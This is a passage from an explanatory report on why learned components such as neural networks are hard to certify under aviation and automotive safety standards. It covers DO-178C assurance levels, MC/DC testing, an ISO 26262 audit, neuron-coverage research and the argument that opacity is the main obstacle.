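# Why machine-learning components are hard to certify in safety-critical systems: opacity or the size of the state space

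## What certification demands of software and what a learned component is

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an independent assessor, that a system meets its safety requirements. Aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices need some form of approval before use. The standards behind that approval assume that people wrote the software from stated requirements and that other people can read it. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions, do not fit these assumptions. Most are neural networks. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft carried no learned components, even in their entertainment systems.

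Some people blame the difficulty of certifying machine-learning components on opacity, meaning that nobody can tell from a trained network's internals why it does what it does. Others blame the size of the state space, which is every combination of inputs, internal states and surroundings that a system can meet, and which is far too large to test case by case. The answer affects where effort should go, because tools that explain a network's decisions would help a good deal if opacity is the main obstacle, but rather little if the number of situations is. The main obstacle may instead be the lack of any precise statement of what the component should do. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how ordinary software gets approved, and civil aviation is the usual reference point.

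### Who approves what

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new type of aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. The authority first establishes the certification basis in consultation with the applicant, the manufacturer seeking approval. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes this basis as the regulations that apply to the aircraft, plus any special conditions. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is a plan for satisfying them. The burden of proof is on the applicant. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular on the safety of aircraft systems, the applicant works out how to show that the design complies, and the FAA then decides whether it does.

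Authorities approve aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. This makes sense because the harm a fault can do depends on where the software is used. A wrong number that would be a nuisance on a seat-back screen may kill everyone on board if it occurs in the flight controls.

### How severity sets the target

The applicant considers what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or worked incorrectly, then sorts each failure condition by its effects into one of five classes. The class limits how often the failure may happen and sets the assurance level of the software involved, a grade of rigour from A down to E.

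| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D |
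| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

The limits are average probabilities, and the FAA treats them as guidelines. Meeting them is some evidence in a design's favour, but not necessarily enough. Under a separate rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

Rushby derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ from the lifetime of a fleet. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 aircraft of a type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each aircraft also has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these 100 conditions should occur in the life of the fleet, each can occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. Historical accident rates give the same figure. Earlier aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of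 these, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing that among 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹. Modern fleets have thousands of aircraft that fly more hours, so the original assumptions no longer hold, but the figure is still used.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

These targets apply to functions such as braking or flight control and do not carry over to the software those functions use. Hydraulic pumps wear out, so engineers can run many of them and count the failures. Software does not wear out, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. A long period without failures may mean only that those circumstances have not yet occurred. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040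 hours without a fault and then failed on 29 February 2020.

Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted by Daniels and Tudor). The testing company Rapita Systems prints 10⁻⁹ beside Level A in its table of levels, and a reader could easily take that figure as a property of the code when it is the target for the function.

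The level determines the amount of work required. Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives in DO-178C at Level A, 69 at Level B and 62 at Level C. At Level A, the developer must meet 33 of the 71 "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author of the work checks it.

The FAA relies on rigour of this kind because exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, since nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, since there would be too many tests. Engineers used to find design errors through exhaustive tests and direct inspection, and for simple systems they still can. For a complex system, the applicant may instead use development assurance, a disciplined process for writing requirements, checking them, and checking the design against them, with more discipline where a failure would do more harm. This bears directly on the dispute about learned components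 because aviation regulators have dealt with untestably large state spaces for decades by accepting evidence about how people built the software in place of a test of every case.

Everything DO-178C adds at the higher levels is further evidence that the software is correct. Rushby describes a conundrum about why this evidence should justify a belief that failures will be rarer. His answer comes from Littlewood and other reliability researchers, who call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. No process can prove that software is perfect, but a more rigorous one can make perfection more likely. Only imperfect software can fail, so the chance of failure is the chance that the software is imperfect multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails, and extra rigour lowers the first of these.

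Holloway and Graydon (2018) later tried to write out the reasoning implicit in DO-178C in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA. They found that in many places neither the standard nor its companion document explains why meeting the objectives is enough. The safety record is better evidence that it is. As of 2011, according to Rushby, investigators had ascribed no crash in passenger service to software error. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software played a part, came later.) He credited this record partly to factors outside the standard, such as the industry's conservatism and its habit of investigating every accident.

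### From requirement to tested code

DO-178C comes at the end of a longer process, which Luettig and colleagues describe. ARP4761A governs the safety assessment and ARP4754B governs system development. These two guidelines pass requirements down to DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex hardware. The software developer then follows a chain of steps. A simplified, invented example is the control of ground spoilers, the panels that rise from a wing after touchdown to press the wheels onto the runway.

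1. **System requirement.** The spoilers must deploy after touchdown and must never deploy in flight.
2. **High-level requirement.** The software shall command deployment when there is weight on the wheels and the pilot has either armed the spoilers or selected reverse thrust. Reviewers check that this complies with the system requirement and that it is accurate and consistent.
3. **Low-level requirement.** Every 20 milliseconds, read three named signals and set the output to true if the first is true and at least one of the others is. This is detailed enough for a programmer to code from, and the standard asks for it from Level C upwards.
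4. **Source code.** A programmer writes the few lines that do this, and at the higher levels a reviewer compares them with the low-level requirement.
5. **Tests.** Testers derive the tests from the requirements, covering both normal and abnormal inputs. They do not derive them from the code, since a tester who works from the code will tend to accept whatever it does as the right answer.
6. **Structural coverage.** A tool or an analyst measures how much of the code those tests exercised.

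Developers must also keep records that link each item to the ones before and after it, as the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) stresses. Anyone should be able to start at a line of code and find the requirement it implements, or start at a requirement and find its code and tests.

The last step, structural coverage, remedies a weakness in tests based on requirements. These tests can show that software does what somebody asked for, but they are bad at showing that it does nothing else, because nobody writes a test for behaviour that no requirement mentions. If the whole set of tests leaves some lines unexecuted, the developer has to account for them. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the lines may be what DO-178C calls extraneous code, which the FAA explains as code that traces to no system or software requirement. Such code could produce unintended behaviour in flight.

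How much coverage is enough depends on the level. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also drive every decision in the program to both of its outcomes. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. The spoiler decision has three conditions, "weight on wheels and (armed or reverse thrust)", which makes eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

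| Test | Weight on wheels | Armed | Reverse thrust | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is weight on the wheels, and their results differ. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for arming, and of tests 3 and 4 for reverse thrust. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", testing only "all three true" and "all true except weight on wheels" would execute every statement and produce both outcomes, but miss the mistake. Test 1 would reveal it, because the faulty code would leave the spoilers down.

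A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC needs as few as *n* + 1 tests. Some airborne programs contain decisions with 36 or more conditions. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination takes 69 billion, or about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC when testing every combination is impractical.

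Rushby points out that, besides making testing thorough, MC/DC forces developers to write detailed requirements, because testers can reach every branch of the code from the requirements only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. It also exposes code that no test can reach. Both effects depend on the program's branches corresponding to decisions that people made for a reason, which is one of several conditions of the scheme that learned components don't meet.

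### Industry, rail and cars

Other sectors share the general idea but differ on the details. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a numerical target. At SIL 4, a system in continuous use should have between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 also allows more use of statistical evidence than DO-178C. Daniels and Tudor think this is a mistake. They reproduce a table from the standard's informative annexes under which existing software could qualify for SIL 4, at 99% confidence, after 4.6 billion hours without failure. That is over 500,000 years, though the hours could be added up across many copies. ISO 26262 adapts the approach to road vehicles, with levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. Carmakers assign a level based on how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the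 car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a driver could avoid the harm.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For example, take a neuron with weights 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1. Given the inputs 6 and 1, it computes 3 − 3 + 1 and outputs 1. Given 2 and 1, it computes 1 − 3 + 1, which is −1, and outputs 0. Without the kink at zero, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships.

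The weights come from training. In supervised learning, the kind developers most often propose for safety-critical systems, engineers choose the number of layers and some settings that govern the learning, then supply examples with the right answers attached. The training program runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. For every weight, it calculates which way a small change would reduce the error, and makes that change. It repeats these steps, often millions of times. The engineers hold back some examples and use them at the end to test the network on data that played no part in training.

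In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe sums up the difference from ordinary software by saying that "the data is the algorithm". He notes that many networks have thousands of neurons in more than a hundred layers. Engineers do not choose the individual weights, and a weight's value cannot be traced to a requirement.

Developers can freeze a network after training by fixing its weights and installing them as data. A frozen network can be built to always give the same output for the same input. The code that runs it is mostly a loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, which is easy to review, but the difficulty lies entirely in the weights. A network that keeps learning in service raises a further problem, because it would soon differ from the version the authority approved.

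### Two networks

This report returns to two examples from opposite ends of the size range. The small one is a neural network of the kind built for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft member of the ACAS X family of airborne collision avoidance systems. The designers of ACAS X treated avoidance as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities and each outcome has a penalty. They then used dynamic programming to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) describes the result as a table of numbers. Such tables can grow very large, and *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues) reports that researchers trained a neural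 network to imitate the table so that the system could run on limited hardware.

The network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the network as a popular benchmark among researchers who try to prove properties of neural networks.

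The large example is a camera network that detects pedestrians for a car or runways for an aircraft. Its input is an image. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is three million numbers, while the collision-avoidance network takes only five. Its output is a set of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score. People make the training data by hand, drawing a box around every object in each image and labelling it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a missing or badly placed box can damage the network's performance. An engineer who doubts an ACAS Xu advisory can compare it with the original table, but there is no such table for the camera network, which was built from labelled pictures alone.

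Designers limit the situations a camera network must handle by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a driving system designed only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. For runway detection, the domain might cover daylight approaches to paved runways within a stated range of distances and angles. Safety engineers then have to ensure that the system operates only inside the domain. This excludes many situations, but far from all the surprising ones. A car that keeps to freeways in good weather can still meet a kind of vehicle that is not in its training data.

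## Where existing standards fail to fit learned components

The chain from requirement to tested code breaks at a different point for each of the two example networks. For the collision-avoidance network, the high-level requirement can be exact, because the network should return the advisory that the original table gives for any five input numbers. The developer then needs low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, but nobody wrote any, and no engineer can explain why one of the weights is 0.41 instead of 0.39. For the camera network, the chain breaks a step earlier, because "detect every pedestrian" is easy to write but hard to turn into a rule that settles whether a given output is right.

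The paperwork for a neural network can look complete because the code that runs the network passes review easily, but that code would pass just as easily with random weights installed. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), writing from the manufacturer's side for the aviation company Xwing, argue that processes like DO-178 cannot be applied to neural networks. Their reasons are that the trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them, and that nobody can directly understand those parameters mathematically.

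*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a 2026 comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, locates the break in the same place. It also treats neural networks as non-deterministic, though a frozen network need not be. It quotes a better description from CoDANN II, an earlier study by EASA and the company Daedalean, in which the link from requirements to implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The developer can show that the weights satisfy the requirement on some percentage of samples, but has no step-by-step derivation to cover the rest.

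### The aviation industry's statement of concerns

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many of aviation's technical standards, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. In April 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, which SAE International issued as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* and EUROCAE as *ER-022*. The committee assessed whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems were compatible with the usual way of developing learned components. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* in Aviation Week, it concluded that the standards were inadequate and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance.

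The committee later reduced its concerns to three gaps in a presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which takes its title from the draft standard meant to fill them:

- Engineers normally work from knowledge, which they express as requirements and models. A learned component comes from data.
- People design ordinary software for other people, who can follow and audit it. The design of a trained model is too complex for people to understand directly.
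- Ordinary source code traces to functional requirements. The low-level design that a training program produces does not trace directly to any functional need.

The gap about data concerns where the statement of correct behaviour comes from, and the other two concern opacity. The size of the input space could still be an obstacle even though it is not on the list. The committee was comparing learned components with ordinary software, which also has far too many states to test, and a comparison of this kind identifies only the difficulties that are new with learned components.

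An earlier study for NASA gave more weight to requirements. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, examined adaptive control and artificial intelligence in aircraft. They started from the principle that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review of verification methods for machine learning, summarise the four certification problems that they identified:

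- **Comprehensive requirements.** Standards call for requirements that completely describe the behaviour. The NASA study presents this as the hardest problem of the four.
- **Verifiable requirements.** Engineers may be unable to say at design time what counts as passing a test. It is also unclear what coverage of source code means for an AI algorithm.
- **Documented design.** Certification needs detailed records, and the developers of these algorithms, often scattered open-source communities, seldom kept them.
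- **Transparent design.** Regulators expect a conventional design that they can follow. Adaptive systems are harder to follow and often non-deterministic, so it is harder to show that they have no unintended functions.

Some of this does not apply to a frozen network. Freezing removes most of the non-determinism, and a company that trains its own network can keep whatever records it likes. But after freezing, it is still hard to write complete requirements and to produce a design that an assessor can follow.

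### A small network under the aerospace standards

Luettig and colleagues tried the aerospace standards on their own system, ADIMA. Their review gave three reasons why the standards do not apply directly: data specifies the behaviour, the models are uncertain, and verification by inspecting the component's internals is limited. ADIMA identifies which coloured LED is plugged into an avionics module by measuring the voltage across it at a series of currents. It could serve cabin lighting, at Level D, or emergency lighting, at Level A. The safety assessment rated mistaking another device for an LED as catastrophic, because it might start a fire.

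The network was tiny, with a single hidden layer. The team treated the code that runs it as ordinary software under DO-178C. A script copied the weights into a data file, and the team classed them as parameter data items, a category for values that affect a program's behavior but aren't part of its executable code. The weights therefore fit an existing category, but a reviewer has nothing to check them against, whereas a maximum voltage can be checked against the data sheet it was copied from.

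The team measured 20 LEDs of each of four colours 20 times each, which gave 1,600 curves for training and validation. The classifier got all of them right, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the team trained until validation accuracy reached 100% and split the curves at random, so measurements of the same LED could end up in both sets. When the team connected motors or left the socket empty, the classifier was wrong every time, mostly with 100% confidence. Part of this was predictable, since it had only four colours to choose from. Its 83.3% accuracy on aged LEDs is more telling, because these did belong to the four colours.

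The team therefore put a second network in front, trained to reproduce normal curves, so that a poor reproduction would indicate an unfamiliar device. It caught the motors but missed a different type of green LED whose curve looked like that of a blue one. The failures appeared when the team tried conditions that the original 1,600 curves did not include. The requirement was not vague, since it said to identify each known colour and return an error for anything unknown, and the network was not large.

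### An audit of the car standard, method by method

Carmakers face the same problem under ISO 26262. Part 6 of the standard lists software development techniques, with recommendations that vary by ASIL. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked each of the 75 techniques against learned components. Of these, 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that only units would be learned and that programmers would still write the architecture.

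About 40% of the unit-level techniques, or 13 to 14 of the 34, did not apply at all. This share was about the same whether they counted every technique or only the recommended or highly recommended ones. The remaining 60% or so carried over, either directly or after some adaptation:

| Category | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies directly | Testing at boundary values | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
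| Applies directly | Fault injection | Engineers can break links or change weights at random |
| Needs adapting | Walk-through of the design | Reviewers cannot follow a neural network as they follow code |
| Does not apply | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has nothing corresponding to it |

Most of the techniques that apply directly to learned components are black-box methods, which do not depend on how the unit was built. The highly recommended ones are concentrated at the lower Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), so the audit's results are less encouraging for the most safety-critical functions.

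The 40% figure should be read with care because it gives a rule about variable names the same weight as any other technique, and partly reflects the standard's bias towards languages like C. Salay and colleagues point out that this bias also makes it hard to accept programs in functional or logic languages, which nobody considers opaque. They suggest that the standard should state each requirement by its intent. For example, the rule on variable names is meant to help people understand the code and notice bugs, so the standard could instead ask for any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. This would treat functional programs more fairly, but a neural network would still fail because it does not meet the intent either.

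Learned components also conflict with parts of the standard other than its list of techniques. The standard's development process starts from a full specification and checks each refinement against it, but a training set is necessarily incomplete. Training cannot count as the check, because the training program fits the model to those same examples. If developers train one network to go from camera image to steering command, there are also no separate units to examine. Any structure an analyst finds inside the network may change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. The audit therefore recommends against encouraging such end-to-end designs.

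Borg and colleagues name two of the clauses in Part 6 that need special treatment, one on inspecting the implementation and one on structural coverage. They note that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, far more than anyone can inspect. A follow-up to the audit, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted each requirement in Part 6 for supervised learning and added new ones to fill gaps. It still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy".

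*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown conventional development assurance can accommodate selected learned systems up to Level C, including a runway-sign classifier. The draft ED-324 also stops at Level C.

### Why ordinary coverage is too easy

Structural coverage, unlike traceability, is too easy for a network to achieve. Every input goes through the same loop of arithmetic, so a single image can execute nearly every line of code. Decision coverage adds little, because the main decision in the code is whether a neuron's sum is above zero, and one image will usually produce both outcomes somewhere in the network. MC/DC adds no further requirement for that decision, since it has only one condition.

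*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified digits and photographs, steered cars or detected malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in each network. Ten pictures are not an adequate test of a steering network, so code coverage, the usual measure of testing, is not useful for these networks.

They proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. The tester scales the outputs of each layer to run from 0 to 1, picks a threshold *t*, and counts a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above *t*:

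neuron coverage = neurons with output above *t* for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

With a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. Pei and colleagues also found some evidence that the measure reflects what a network is doing. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, compared with about 46 for images of two different digits.

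Neuron coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network in which the same input produces 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. This may be why full coverage looks easy to reach in other reports. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% coverage, and adds that unusual faults still turn up after coverage is complete.

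Full neuron coverage is also a weak criterion. If each of the 268 neurons in that digit classifier counts as on or off, there are 2²⁶⁸ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰. Many of them can never occur, but a test set can switch on every neuron once while trying only a handful of those that can. MC/DC also leaves most combinations untried, but a tester can work out from the requirement what each condition should do, and nobody has a comparable account of what an individual neuron in the classifier is for.

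Researchers soon proposed finer measures. In k-multisection coverage, the tester records the range of each neuron's output on the training data and divides it into *k* sections, and the tests must reach every section. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 and *k* is 5, some test must produce a value between 0 and 2, another between 2 and 4, and so on. Boundary coverage counts outputs that fall outside the training range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes an adaptation of MC/DC that includes checking whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that computes six such measures and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft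 as they taxi.

### Does neuron coverage find faults?

A coverage measure is useful to an assessor only if test sets with high coverage are better at revealing faults. The first evidence was mixed. Pei and colleagues altered images of digits until several networks trained for the same task disagreed about them, so they did not need to know the right answer in advance. They did this three times with the added goal of increasing neuron coverage and three times without it. The added goal raised coverage by only about one percentage point and made the altered images 7% to 30% more diverse, but it reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. They did not regard this as a loss, since many disagreements can have the same underlying cause.

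Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger test. They took eight networks, from 478 neurons to more than 560,000, which recognised digits, classified small photographs or predicted steering angles. They generated the tests with two standard adversarial attacks, algorithms that make small changes to an input so that the network gets it wrong. To these attacks they added a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons, and they varied its strength. This produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of a good test set:

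| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds faults (the attack succeeds) | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Outputs are spread evenly over the possible answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Higher coverage usually went with worse tests, or at least with no better ones. This is strong evidence against generating tests by increasing coverage, and Harel-Canada and colleagues present it that way, without saying that the measure is useless. Their method may exaggerate the negative results, because an attack that optimizes for both coverage and errors has to trade one against the other. The faults were also all adversarial, so the experiment does not settle whether coverage would help an engineer choose among ordinary photographs of pedestrians in the rain.

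*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives another reason to doubt the earlier favourable results. It reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the fine subdivisions that coverage measures define, while natural images are very sparse there. Searching for adversarial inputs will therefore reveal many faults and also raise coverage, but the faults are probably found because of the search rather than the higher coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, published the same year, reached the conclusion in its title.

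### What researchers have proposed since

Later measures are meant to capture something more meaningful than whether a neuron switched on. Surprise coverage compares a network's internal activity on a test input with its activity on the training data. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) uses the importance of individual parts of the network to judge how varied a test set is.

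The most ambitious coverage measure is NLC, or neural coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has no thresholds and adds up the absolute values of each neuron's output variance over the test set and the covariances between neurons in the same layer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC lacks the basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though no test was removed.

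Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. Starting with +10 and −10 gives 100, and the tester discards +5 and −5 because they would lower it. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order lowered the score by as much as 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can never report reaching 100%. This is a serious defect for certification, because an applicant and an authority need to agree in advance on when testing may stop.

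Another option is to measure coverage of the inputs instead of the neurons. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue for measures that do not depend on the network's structure, partly because frequent retraining makes structural measures burdensome. Kim and colleagues describe one such measure, input domain coverage, in which a second model compresses the inputs into a few features and the tester tries combinations of them. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. It may well be the better way to choose tests, but unlike structural coverage in DO-178C, it does not expose parts of the program that no requirement calls for.

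### Which obstacle causes which failure

We can assign these failures to causes by imagining each obstacle removed in turn and asking whether the failure would disappear. The collision-avoidance network is a useful test case because it has a precise specification and still cannot supply low-level requirements. The number of rows for each obstacle is a poor measure of its importance. Standards such as DO-178C rely heavily on people reading the design, so an audit against them will find many failures due to opacity.

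| Failure | Obstacle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for recognising pedestrians are incomplete | Lack of a specification | Being able to read the weights would not supply a definition of a pedestrian |
| Testers have no general rule for the right answer to a new image | Lack of a specification | People have to label each image by hand |
| Weights do not trace to requirements | Opacity | This happens even where the high-level requirement is exact |
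| Reviewers cannot inspect the design or walk through it | Opacity | The weights are visible but nobody can follow them |
| Some coding rules have no counterpart in a network | Partly opacity | Many rules fit only C-like languages, but their purpose is to make code understandable |
| A network with perfect validation scores misclassifies aged LEDs | Size of the state space | The data covered only some of the conditions the device can meet |
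| A few inputs achieve full code coverage | Opacity | The behaviour is in the weights, which contain no readable branches to exercise |
| Neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults | Opacity and size | Nobody knows what most neurons stand for, and their combinations are too many to try |
| Tests do not expose unintended behaviour | Opacity and size | Nobody can pick out the unrequested part by reading, or find it by trying every input |

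## The case for opacity as the main obstacle

The standards for aircraft and car software rely so heavily on people reading the design that a neural network is bound to fail many of their clauses. That alone does not make opacity the main obstacle, since authorities could rewrite the clauses. People who make the more serious case argue that no amount of testing could replace examining the design, whatever the standards required. Judging their argument takes some care, because writers use several terms for being able to see inside a component and often swap one for another.

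### Five terms that are easy to confuse

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) notes that "explainability" and "interpretability" have many meanings, some conflicting, across authors and fields. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021), a review of 217 papers, groups traceability and interpretability under explainability. The table below distinguishes five terms and applies each to the collision-avoidance network built for ACAS Xu.

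| Term | Meaning | Does the ACAS Xu network have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can get at the internals, such as the code, the weights and the training data | Yes, in the versions that researchers use as a benchmark |
| Interpretability | A person who studies the internals can work out what the parts do | No |
| Explainability | Somebody can give a person a usable account of why the component produced an output | Partly: the original table shows why an advisory is sensible, but not how the network arrived at it |
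| Traceability | Each part of the design has a recorded link to a requirement | No: the requirement is exact, but no weight traces to it |
| Analysability | People or mathematical tools can establish the behaviour by examining the design, and not only by running it | Yes, for some properties |

Opacity is a lack of interpretability, and an opaque component can still be analysable. The single neuron described earlier has weights 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1. If its first input always lies between 0 and 10 and its second between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the inputs are 10 and 0, which gives 5 − 0 + 1 = 6. It is smallest when they are 0 and 1, which gives −2, and the neuron turns that into 0. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 6. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require anyone to know what the neuron is for. Researchers have extended this kind of reasoning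 to whole networks, including the one for ACAS Xu.

A component can also be explainable without being analysable. A neural network that processes camera images might come with a display that highlights the part of the picture that mattered most to a detection. A driver could find that useful, but it would not help establish how the network will respond to the next picture.

### The argument, premise by premise

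The argument from opacity has five steps:

1. Certification at the highest assurance levels requires evidence that a component has no harmful unintended behaviour.
2. Tests alone cannot supply this evidence.
3. Somebody must therefore examine the design.
4. Nobody can examine learned weights.
5. Nobody can therefore certify a learned component at those levels.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defends the early steps most fully. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that classical assurance rests on "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, its hazards and how the designers have dealt with each one.

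Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks: showing that the specifications satisfy the requirements (intent), that the implementation satisfies the specifications (correctness), and that any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). In their example of innocuity, a developer may need only the trigonometric functions from a software library but installs the whole library, and someone has to show that the rest is harmless. The FAA has proposed much the same three properties as an alternative to DO-178C, though Tambon and colleagues found little sign that industry had adopted them.

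The meaning of innocuity is less clear for a neural network. A stray routine in a library might overwrite memory or lock up the processor, but the ACAS Xu network can only return one of five advisories, so the worst it can do is return the wrong one. For a component like this, showing that it does nothing harmful is nearly the same task as showing that it does the right thing. The premise still holds, but it requires evidence about wrong outputs, which an assessor might be able to get without examining the component's internals.

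**The limits of testing.** If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby put its chance of running another *n* hours without failure at about even. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would therefore have to test for about 10⁹ hours, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take over a century. Driverless cars present a similar problem. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby think driverless cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a hundredfold improvement means one fatal accident in roughly 400 million hours.

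Knowledge of the design reduces the testing needed. If traditional assurance has made an assessor 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours without failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. A new aircraft type also doesn't need evidence for its whole lifetime before it enters service. If few copies fly in the first year, confidence in 10⁵ hours may be enough, which takes 10⁴ hours of testing, and the first year in service then provides evidence for the second. This is how authorities can accept conventional software against a target that no test could demonstrate. But the tenfold multiplier depends on the 95% confidence, which came from understanding the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that learned components may not be eligible for the multiplier. Without it, 10⁵ hours of testing would give only a 50% chance of getting through the first year without failure.

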